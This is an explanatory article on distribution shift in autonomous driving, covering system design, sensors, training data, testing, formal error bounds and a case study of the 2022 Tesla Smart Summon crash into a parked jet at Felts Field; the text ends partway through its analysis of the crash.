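# Distribution shift in autonomous driving: why driving systems fail in unfamiliar situations, with the 2022 Tesla crash into a parked jet as a case

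## How driving systems learn, and who is meant to be driving

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team took a camera-guided Mercedes on a 1,600-kilometre trip over open roads, and the software drove 95 per cent of the time, as Miller relates in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Today the public can use the technology in two forms: private cars with assistance software that a human must supervise, and robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

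Driving systems depend on machine learning. Engineers fit a program to a very large number of examples rather than writing out a description of every vehicle, kerb and pedestrian. The program tends to do well on scenes that resemble its examples and can do badly on scenes that do not. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the examples and the scenes the program encounters in use. In April 2022 a Tesla ran into a parked Cirrus jet at Felts Field, an airfield in Spokane, Washington. Whether the crash was a failure under distribution shift depends on what the software had learned, what the sensors could measure, and who was responsible for stopping the car.

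### One parked van, two designs

A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour along a street with one lane each way. Sixty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped half in the lane with its hazard lights on. A human driver would slow down, check for oncoming traffic and steer round it.

Engineers long divided this job among separate programs, an arrangement called a modular pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual sequence as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and speed, such as a stationary van two metres wide and sixty metres away. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. The van will most likely stay put, while an oncoming cyclist will be alongside it in four seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed, in this case slowing down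 to let the cyclist through and then passing the van with a metre to spare. Control converts the path into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes.

In the classic design of a driving system, perception was learned from data, because nobody can write down what a van looks like from every angle. Prediction used both simple physics and learned models. Planning mostly followed rules that engineers wrote, such as a minimum gap beside a parked vehicle, and control used equations.

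In early systems, programmers also decided what the list recorded about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Anything left out of the record never reached the planner. If the van's rear ramp is down and the record has no entry for ramps, the planner treats the van as a metre shorter than it is. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that perception teams optimise for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that the hand-over between programs discards information the sensors had captured.

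This arrangement makes mistakes easier to trace. When the car passes too close to the van, engineers can inspect each program's output to find out whether the van was missing from the list, was listed with the wrong size, or was listed correctly and the planner's rule was at fault.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned network that turns sensor input into a path or directly into controls. In outline, training on the same scene begins when the network receives video from a recorded drive past a van and produces a path. A training program compares this path with the one the human driver took and computes the error. It then works backwards through the network, calculating how much each internal number contributed to the error and adjusting each one slightly to reduce it. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's driving software, described these corrections, called gradients, as flowing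 "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", Teslarati reported. After a great many clips, the network steers round vans, leaving a gap based on those that drivers left in the recordings, without having been given a rule about clearance. Training by copying recorded driving is called imitation learning.

Tesla once used a modular design but later dropped it. Elluswamy conceded that separate modules were far easier to debug, but said his team had found it very hard to put human judgements about driving into code.

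An "end-to-end" system can still have separate modules, because the phrase describes a way of training, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer. Waymo is the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts in its own cars. A fast "sensor fusion encoder" combines the sensor readings and locates objects. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry; Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. During training, Waymo uses errors in the path to correct all three parts.

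A separate layer then checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based, but it tests each path against fixed physical limits and traffic law. For the parked van, the learned parts propose a way round, and the check should block any path that clips the van. Waymo's design therefore now uses written rules to reject paths instead of choosing them.

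Developers still disagree about how much structure to keep. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for driverless service at scale. Models in the style of large language models respond slowly and can misplace objects. They are also hard to validate, whereas engineers can check a system that lists objects by comparing the list with the street. Tesla and the start-up Wayve are betting on simpler designs, which have often won in other fields of AI once they were large enough. The Understanding AI article suggests that both camps exaggerate, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". That seems fair. The designs differ considerably in how easily engineers can trace a fault, but less in how vulnerable they are to unfamiliar scenes, since all of them rely on learned networks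 to interpret sensor readings.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it. It is the only sensor on the car that can capture the markings on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer how far away an object is from its apparent size, from how the image changes as the car moves, or from overlapping views. Cameras also need light from another source, and glare can blind them.

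Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional outline of whatever they hit, by day or night. It detects a surface sixty metres ahead whether or not any software can identify the object. Radar works similarly with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed as well as distance and works through heavy rain, fog or dust.

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, has eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar. According to Miller, Tesla argues that people drive with their eyes and that road builders designed signs and signals for eyes. Cost also mattered. In 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. Miller, writing in late 2025, objected that human eyes cope with darkness in ways cameras cannot, and doubted that software alone could make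 up for it. Tesla has since put the Cybercab into commercial service, which shows that a camera-only car can carry paying passengers without a driver, but not how its safety compares.

The two companies also disagree about maps. Waymo gives its cars detailed maps of the streets they serve and treats the maps as an additional input that helps when visibility is poor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called such maps a mistake, arguing that a car that needs them will fail when the street changes. That is a reasonable objection to a car that trusts its map over its sensors. Waymo responds that its software updates the maps continuously and leaves the onboard computer free to deal with whatever is new.

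### Where the examples come from

Much of the training data comes from recordings made by cars on the road. Tesla collects them from its customers' cars. Its engineers look for situations that the software handled poorly, pull similar clips from the fleet, retrain the network on them and send the new version back to the cars. Miller puts Tesla's collection in 2019 at over a billion miles, and Waymo's at about ten million. Waymo relied for years on recordings of skilled human driving. It now also trains on recordings from its driverless cars, which have covered far more miles than its human drivers did. Software it calls the Critic flags poor driving, and engineers then generate a better alternative for the same moment and add it to the training data.

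Some training also needs human labels. A worker draws a box round a van in a recorded image and labels it "van", and the network learns from many such labelled images. An end-to-end model can learn from the path the recorded driver took, but most developers still add labelled tasks such as object detection. Guan and colleagues consider these added tasks one of the main reasons that modern systems work at all.

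The third source is simulation. Zeng and Dong (2026) observe in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that dangerous events are sparse even in enormous collections of recordings, and nobody can stage them safely at scale. Waymo (2026) has built a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar data. One demonstration starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then continues with generated images as the simulated car takes evasive action. Developers can also use reinforcement learning in simulation, where the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results, so a human need not have driven the scene first. But a simulator is only a model of the road, and Zeng and Dong warn that the gap between purely synthetic worlds and real streets is far from trivial.

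### Scoring a plan and letting it drive

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to run it on a recording and measure how far its planned path departs from what the human did. This is open-loop testing. A common score is the average displacement error,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - h_t\rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the position the model planned for time step $t$, $h_t$ is the position the human driver reached, and $T$ is the number of steps.

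Suppose the recorded driver waited three seconds behind the van and then went round it. A model that goes round at once, through a safe gap, is scored as many metres off. A model that copies the human but steers twenty centimetres closer to the van scores very well. The second model's error also doesn't affect what it sees next, because the next frame was recorded from the human's position. On a real road, the next frame would come from twenty centimetres closer to the van, and the model would have to recover from a position that its training examples may hardly contain.

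In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it meets next. These tests usually run in a simulator, where an oncoming cyclist brakes or swerves if the car pulls out. Waymo compares open-loop replay, which lacks this feedback, to stepping into a video in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to you.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank models differently. Guan and colleagues discuss a comparison between NAVSIM, an open-loop test that scores plans on real recordings with traffic that does not react, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test that lets models drive in a simulator. Open-loop scores that include safety predicted the simulator results better than distance from the human path alone did, but some models still ranked differently in the two tests. Closed-loop results are stronger evidence about driving, but anything unrealistic in the simulator affects them, so Guan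 and colleagues recommend at least one test of each kind.

### Who must respond when the system fails

None of this determines who is responsible for noticing a mistake. That responsibility is usually described on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains by who drives and who monitors.

At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the human is still the driver and must stay fully attentive. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which customers use in their own cars, is a Level 2 system, though its name long suggested otherwise. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name in early 2024. If FSD misjudges the parked van, it may give no warning, and the person in the driver's seat has to see the problem and brake. A Level 2 crash therefore usually involves both a software failure and a failure by the driver to supervise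 it.

At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. Nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, so the system needs a fallback of its own, such as bringing itself to a safe stop. Its developer also has to set the places and conditions in which it may drive, its operational design domain. (Level 3 falls between: the car drives, but a human must take over on request.)

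An automation level describes how driving duties are divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. For example, Tesla's robotaxis have supervising drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules, while those in Texas and Florida have none.

NHTSA is the US federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees their repair. In a recall, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect is legally required to notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the defect for free. Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* explains that the same rules apply when the only fix needed is an over-the-air software update.

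### Where the cars drive at the end of 2026

Waymo opened its public service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

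In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered the entire driverless fleet, which Rivers (2026) put at 4,488 vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

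Tesla now operates at both levels. Alongside FSD (Supervised), it runs a Robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and safety monitors on board. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight cities with the service in November 2026: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, besides the supervised cars in the Bay Area. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that such a car meets the federal standards. Cybercab service began in Dallas in November, and Tesla has announced a Miami launch for 10 December.

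Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the Robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker. Tesla has not made clear whether the 10 million miles include supervised rides or earlier testing. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August.

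## What distribution shift is, and what it is not

When a robotaxi service opens in a new city, its cars use a model that engineers trained largely on examples from other places. The streets, weather and other drivers may all differ from those in the examples. To decide whether these differences caused a particular failure, we need to describe them exactly, which requires some notation.

### Two distributions and two error rates

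Let $x$ be an input, such as the camera images from one moment, and let $y$ be the right response to it, such as the label "pedestrian" or a safe path. The training distribution $P$ gives the frequency of each pair of input and response in the data that the model learned from. A second distribution, $Q$, gives the frequency of each pair once the system is in use. For a model $f$ and a penalty $\ell$ for wrong responses, the expected errors are

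$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, these are the shares of inputs the model gets wrong.

Distribution shift means that the training and test distributions differ ($P \neq Q$). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding six names for the same idea, and one paper that used "covariate shift" to mean nearly the opposite of what most others meant. Ten years later, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, still found no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and observed that people use the term for any failure of a model on new data. Here, OOD describes an input that is rare in or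 absent from the training distribution.

$P$ and $Q$ always differ a little, since no set of recordings matches next week's traffic exactly. A shift matters when it opens a gap between $R_P$ and $R_Q$, and the gap can be large even when every kind of scene is familiar. Take a model that fails on 0.1 per cent of scenes in clear weather and 5 per cent of scenes in fog. If 1 per cent of the training data is foggy, the average error is

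$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% = 0.149\%.$$

In a city where 30 per cent of scenes are foggy, it is

$$0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.30 \times 5\% = 1.57\%.$$

That is about ten times higher, though the model has not changed. A test on 10,000 scenes with the original mix would include about 100 foggy ones and produce about 15 failures, five of them in fog. An engineer who sorted the failures by weather would see that a third of them came from the 1% of scenes with fog, which the average failure rate alone does not show.

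If $P$ contained no fog, the test average would be 0.1 per cent however the model performed in fog, because fog would have zero weight in the sum. The error in fog might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, which would make the average in the foggy city 1.57 or 15.07 per cent. A larger test of the same kind would estimate $R_P$ more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about fog. Any confidence about fog would have to rest on an assumption that foggy scenes resemble clear ones in the respects the model relies on.

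Statisticians were writing about distribution shift by about 2000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to describe it as a safety problem. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns its methods on factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. The paper says that a model outside its training distribution should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. It attributes much of the danger to failures of detection. A learned check on whether a route is clear can fail silently when its inputs differ enough from the training data, and the safeguard then fails at the same time as the system it protects.

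### What can change

Fog is a case of covariate shift. The scenes change in kind or frequency, so $P(x) \neq Q(x)$. The right response to each scene, such as recognizing a pedestrian, stays the same, so $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$.

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured such shifts in a simulator built from real recordings. They trained small camera-only models, mainly on a dry rural road in summer daylight with other cars present, and then changed one factor at a time. Moving to urban streets cut the success rate by about 31 per cent on average, as did moving to night. Replacing the cars with animals cut it by about 10 per cent, and adding rain by about 7 per cent. Changing both scene and time of day reduced success slightly less than changing either alone, perhaps because street lighting restores some contrast. Models that used image features learned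 from large, general image collections stayed above 85 per cent success with three factors changed at once, while single-frame models without them fell below 50 per cent. Each run lasted under seven seconds, so the figures don't transfer to commercial cars, but they show that how different a scene looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how much the change will harm performance.

The frequencies of the classes can also change while each class looks as it always did: $P(y) \neq Q(y)$, but $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector sent to a country with more pedestrians. Suppose that 10 per cent of the upright shapes at the roadside in the training data are people and the rest are posts. A certain blurry outline appears for 60 per cent of people and 20 per cent of posts. By Bayes' rule, the outline is a person with probability

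$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%.$$

Where 40 per cent of the shapes are people, the same calculation gives a 67 per cent chance that the outline is a person. A detector that learned to call the outline a post, because that was the more likely answer where it was trained, will usually be wrong abroad.

In concept shift, the same scene calls for a different response, so $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$. The standard driving example is which side of the road to drive on. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes four simulated vehicles in Boston using a driving policy from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. One drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the episode, three had collided and none had reached its goal.

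A second experiment, which moved a policy from right-hand to left-hand traffic, had a different result. *TerraZero* (2026) trained the policy in simulation on US maps only and tested it on Singapore's streets. It scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded progress along whatever lanes the vehicle was on, so that the policy learned to follow the lane layout rather than keep to one side of the road.

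Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends partly on what the input contains. If $x$ is a picture of an unmarked road, the correct side to drive on differs between Boston and Singapore. If $x$ also includes the legal direction of each lane, "follow the lane" is correct in both cities, and moving between them is a covariate shift. A model trained in only one country can still fail after the move, because it may have learned to keep to one side and ignore the lane directions.

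Moving a driving system to a new place usually changes several things at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both the scenes and the right responses change, judging them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. But such cases are normal for a driving system that crosses a border. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a model trained only on Boston recordings. The model's planned paths collided 0.01 per cent of the time in Boston and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.51 per cent of the time in three districts of Singapore. Adjusting the model during the test cut the 0.45 per cent rate to 0.25 per cent, but the 0.51 per cent rate only to 0.47 per cent. These totals don't separate the effect of driving on the other side of the road from that of unfamiliar buildings, vegetation or traffic.

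Separating a change in scenes from a change in the right responses requires labelled examples from both places. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes the usual method, which changes the scenes while holding the right responses fixed, then changes the responses, and records how much the error rises at each step. In the fog example, the change in scenes accounts for the whole rise of 1.421 percentage points. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the part due to scenes again, using an intermediate distribution that favours scenes common in both places. For the fog example, their formula gives a mix with 2.3 per cent fog and an average error of 0.213 per cent. The rise from 0.149 to 0.213 per cent then reflects more of the hard scenes that training already covered, and the much larger rise from there to 1.57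 per cent reflects scenes that were scarce in training. They warn against reading too much into the exact boundary between the two. These distinctions help in choosing a remedy. Retraining can give more weight to hard but familiar scenes, scarce scenes have to be collected, and changed responses call for fresh labels or an extra input such as lane direction.

### A limit on how bad it can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error in use. It covers models that sort inputs into two classes. In words, the error in use is at most the training error, plus a measure of how different the inputs are, plus the error that remains even for the best single model for both settings. In symbols, for every model $h$ in a set of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$,

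$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

$R_P(h)$ is the error on the training distribution. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the inputs alone:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

Computing it means finding the pair of candidate models whose rate of disagreement differs most between training inputs and inputs in use. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error, $R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$, that any single model $h^*$ in the set achieves across both distributions.

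The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, the error of $h$ in use is at most the error of $h^*$ in use plus the share of inputs on which the two models disagree. Second, moving from $Q$ to $P$ changes that share by at most half the divergence. Third, the two models can disagree on an input from $P$ only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$.

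For the foggy city, suppose the set contains two models that agree on every clear scene and disagree on every foggy one. They disagree on 1 per cent of $P$ and 30 per cent of $Q$, so half the divergence is 29 percentage points. The bound is then 29.149 per cent plus $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at most 1.719 percentage points because the fog model itself achieves that. The true error was 1.57 per cent. The bound is much higher because it has to hold even for the worst model that could have fitted the training data equally well, and most models are much better than that.

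Engineers can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a classifier to tell training scenes from new ones. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the smaller the estimated divergence. (The full theorem adds a term for the error from using limited samples.) They cannot estimate $\lambda$ this way, because it depends on the right responses in the new place, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable". *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero when both places share one labelling rule that some model in the set can represent. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) adds that researchers typically assume it is small. But if pictures of unmarked roads are identical in two countries, and "keep left" is right in one and wrong in the other, every model's errors in the two countries add up to 1. The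 divergence is then zero but $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound is at least 1 and does not rule out any error rate in the new country.

Assuming covariate shift does not remove this difficulty, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They alternated training points and new points along a line, extremely close together, and labeled every training point 0 and every new point 1. No point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label and the covariate-shift assumption holds. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable by the divergence measure, yet a model that fits the training data perfectly gets nearly every new point wrong. The construction is artificial, but a camera also never records exactly the same image twice, so new driving images do not occur in the training set either. Amodei and colleagues called the covariate-shift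 assumption untestable for a related reason, since checking it requires the right responses, which nobody has collected yet.

### Failures that resemble shift

Suppose that fog makes up 1 per cent of scenes both in training and in use. The model still fails on one foggy scene in twenty, but $P$ and $Q$ are equal and the overall error in use matches the test's 0.149 per cent. The model is handling a rare but familiar event badly. Sinha and colleagues note more generally that a model fitted to a finite sample can do poorly on rare inputs even without a shift.

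The distinction is less clear when an event is so rare that the sample missed it. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this with recording the results of a million lottery tickets, which will probably not include a grand prize. Because $P$ here means the distribution in the collected data, a missed event counts as OOD even if the world has stayed the same. Engineers call the very many events of this kind the long tail. Koopman also argues that any mistake not due to defective equipment is by definition a case of under-training. That definition seems too broad to be useful, because it doesn't help to tell such mistakes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic sign that a model fails to learn because of the training settings, a problem for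 which more pictures of the sign are not the obvious solution. Koopman accepts that extra training may fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful effort to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Blocked or blinded sensors are harder to classify. Hodge and colleagues count a blurred camera as a cause of covariate shift. This is reasonable if no training image was blurred, because the model's input then consists of pixel values unlike those it was trained on. Training on blurred images often helps, as it would with any other unfamiliar scene. But a camera whose lens is covered in mud records nothing about the cyclist ahead, so no training could enable a model to detect the cyclist in that image. The solution is to clean the lens with a wiper, use a second sensor or stop the car.

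A failure to detect a cyclist is best classed as distribution shift if a person could still make out the cyclist in the same image, and as a sensing failure if nobody could. A sensing failure may lead to a further failure, because the software still has to respond to a blank image, and its training data may not have included examples of how to do so.

In other failures, the system perceives the situation correctly but applies the wrong priorities. A car detects an ambulance behind it and a red light ahead, and it stays put because its rules rank obeying the light above making way. Amodei and colleagues separate accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would cause harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from those caused by poor training data. If engineers wrote the ranking, the ambulance case is a wrong objective. An end-to-end model learns the ranking from examples,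 so the distinction is weaker. Koopman describes a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed, the car should stop and then proceed; if the person is a road worker holding the sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The pole, person and sign are all familiar, but the training data may have lacked the combination, and the resulting mistake could look like a wrong priority.

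A software update can also make a car drive worse on streets that have not changed. In the notation above, $Q$ stays the same and $f$ changes. Hodge and colleagues would still call some of these faults covariate shift. In their example, one program passes a temperature in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit, so a learned component further along receives numbers unlike those in its training. The label is accurate for that component but misleading for an investigator looking at the whole car, because the fix is to correct or withdraw the update, and new recordings of the road would not help.

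### Five questions for an incident

These distinctions reduce to a checklist:

1. Was the input unlike the training data?
2. Did the system sense it and represent it correctly?
3. Did the right response differ from the one learned?
4. Was the system outside its stated limits?
5. Had the software changed rather than the world?

An unfamiliar combination of familiar things counts as unlike the training data. If the input was unfamiliar but the right response was the usual one, the case is covariate shift. If the right response has changed, the case is concept shift, even if the road looks ordinary. If the system represented everything correctly and the right response was the one it had learned, the main suspected cause of the failure is how it ranked the facts.

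Whether a situation falls within a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle, is a separate question from whether the training data covered it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, so a car that meets one is being used where its makers never claimed it would work. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may be almost absent from the training images, in which case the makers have claimed more than their data supports.

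A hypothetical robotaxi company collected all its training data in a warm, dry city and has now opened in a northern one, with stated limits that allow light snow. One morning a low drift of loose powder lies across a lane, and human drivers slow down and go through it. The robotaxi's lidar measures the drift accurately, but the software classes it as a solid barrier, so the car brakes hard and a van hits it from behind. The car was inside its limits, and nobody had changed the software. This is covariate shift, because the input was unlike the training data but the right response to a powder drift is the same in both cities. The company is also at fault for setting limits that its data did not support.

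In the other invented case, a software update makes a car with driver assistance brake late for a cyclist on the first foggy morning of autumn. Local reporters blame the fog, but it is a coincidence. The training data contains plenty of fog, the manual permits driving in it, and a cyclist in fog calls for the same braking as before. The car's log also shows the cyclist at the correct distance and speed from forty-five metres away. The update had reached the car two days earlier, and when engineers run the recording through the previous version, it commands braking in good time. Replaying the recording is a fair test here because the two versions respond differently before either would have moved the car away from its recorded position. The driver's failure to brake is a separate matter.

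Both cases were easy to judge because whoever invents a case also decides what the training data contained. Outsiders investigating a real crash seldom see that data. Cai and colleagues' method needs samples from both $P$ and $Q$, but a crash investigator may have only one video and a partial log. Calling a scene "out-of-distribution" is therefore usually an inference from what the company has disclosed, how the software behaved in similar scenes, and whether other explanations fit worse.

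How common a situation seems to people is weak evidence of whether a system's training data included it. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, a common sight in wet cities. He concludes that the system had "apparently" not been trained in rain or in construction zones. Even as a specialist whose team had found the fault through testing, he had to infer what was missing from the data.

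## The Tesla that drove into a parked jet

Outsiders have even less evidence about the Felts Field crash. Most of it is a 16-second video that appeared on Reddit in April 2022. The Verge, in *A Tesla vehicle using ‘Smart Summon’ appears to crash* (2022), thought it was a phone recording of security-camera footage.

A Tesla, apparently a Model Y, moves slowly into view towards a parked Cirrus Vision Jet, a small single-engine private jet. The front of the car passes under the jet's tail, and the windscreen and roof hit it, according to a MotorTrend description quoted by Boing Boing (2022). The car keeps going for several seconds, pushing the tail sideways and swinging the whole aircraft round. Jalopnik's *Tesla In "Summon" Mode Rams $2 Million Private Jet* puts the turn at 90 degrees, while Motherboard puts it at 180. Someone who seems to be the owner then comes into view to look at the damage,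 according to InsideEVs's *Watch This Tesla Model Y Self-Drive Right Into A Plane*.

### What rests on the word of witnesses

The video does not show why the car was moving, and Car Throttle noted in *Watch A Tesla Model Y Crash Into A $3.5M Private Jet* that the footage leaves it unclear whether anyone was at the wheel. The Reddit user who posted it, smiteme, told Jalopnik that "someone used Summon so no one was in the car". Summon is Tesla's name for features that let an owner move an empty car by phone. Another Reddit user, who claimed to have seen the crash, said the owner was inside a nearby hangar at the time, according to Bateman in *Watch a driverless Tesla plough into a '$3.5m' private jet*. A commenter on AVweb's report gave a different, second-hand account, in which a friend of the owner was holding the phone.

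Cirrus confirmed that the aircraft was a Vision Jet but said nothing about the cause. The airport did not answer reporters, so it is unclear how a private car got onto the tarmac. No log from the car or official finding has become public. The best guess is still that Summon was active, because nobody has offered another account and a person at the wheel would probably have braked on hitting an aircraft.

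The reports also disagree on smaller points. The poster valued the jet at $3.5 million, Plane & Pilot's *Driver Summons Tesla Right into Parked Vision Jet* (2022) at around $3 million and Jalopnik at $2 million. The Verge reports that the video was posted on a Thursday, while Bateman gives Friday. *Incident 178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the crash itself to that Thursday, 21 April. These differences don't help explain the crash, but they show how much of the coverage relies on one or two Reddit posts. The database also files the crash under "lack of capability or robustness", a category that was chosen by a program and is broad enough to fit almost any fault in the car.

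### How Smart Summon works

Tesla released Smart Summon in 2019. According to Tesla's *Model Y Owner's Manual*, the owner stands within 65 metres of the car and holds down a button in the phone app. The car shifts into gear and drives slowly towards the phone's GPS position, steering round obstacles, until it is within a metre of the owner. It uses cameras and ultrasonic sensors, which send out pulses of sound and time the echoes to measure how far away things are. The car stops if the owner lets go of the button, the phone loses its connection or the software detects that the path is blocked.

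In the United States, a person using Smart Summon can be up to 65 metres from the car, so someone inside a hangar could well have been in range. Some of the confusion about the crash comes from a shorter limit of about six metres, which Jalopnik quoted. Tesla's *Smart Summon* gives that limit, but the page is for cars sold outside the United States. One AVweb reader, working from a similar figure, decided that the crash must have been a stunt, since nobody standing that close could have failed to see it coming.

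If Summon was driving, a full explanation of the crash has to account for two things in the seconds after the impact. The button must still have been down, or its release had not yet taken effect. The software must also have failed to detect that the path was blocked, even with the jet's tail against the windscreen.

### Four explanations

The explanation closest to distribution shift is that the software had not learned about aircraft. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model X Owner Summons SUV Into A Jet* (2022), which gets the model of the car wrong, called the crash an "edge case" that could help Tesla's AI learn. This explanation requires that Smart Summon used a learned model to judge whether the way was clear, that the training data held few or no aircraft tails seen from a car, and that this gap made the model miss this one. The first is likely, since the feature relied on cameras. The second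 is plausible because Tesla's recordings came from customers' cars, which rarely drive among parked jets, but the company has not published what the data contained.

The third premise is the weak one. A car can avoid hitting an aircraft without recognizing it as one. It only has to detect that something solid fills the space ahead, which is what an occupancy network predicts. A car whose model did this poorly would also hit familiar objects with awkward shapes, and in that case the crash would not have depended on the object being a jet.

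AVweb reported a rival theory from Tesla forums that the car's obstacle sensors do not reach high enough to detect a tail four feet (1.2 metres) above the ground. The point of contact supports this theory, because the front of the car went under the tail and the windscreen hit first. The manual supports it too, since Tesla cautions there that Smart Summon may not stop for "very high objects such as a shelf". *Park Assist*, Tesla's instructions for a feature that warns drivers of nearby obstacles, also excludes objects too far above the sensors.

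Some rough geometry shows how this could happen. Suppose the ultrasonic sensors sit in the bumper half a metre above the ground, so that the tail is 0.7 metres higher than they are. Seen from a sensor at distance $d$, the tail is at an angle above the horizontal of

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{0.7}{d}\right).$$

The upward angle from the sensor to the tail is 13 degrees at three metres, 35 degrees at one metre and 54 degrees at half a metre. If the sensor covered 30 degrees upwards (an illustrative figure), the tail would leave its range of view at about 1.2 metres, just when the car most needed to stop. The sensor might have picked up an echo from further away, but a curved surface can reflect much of the sound elsewhere.

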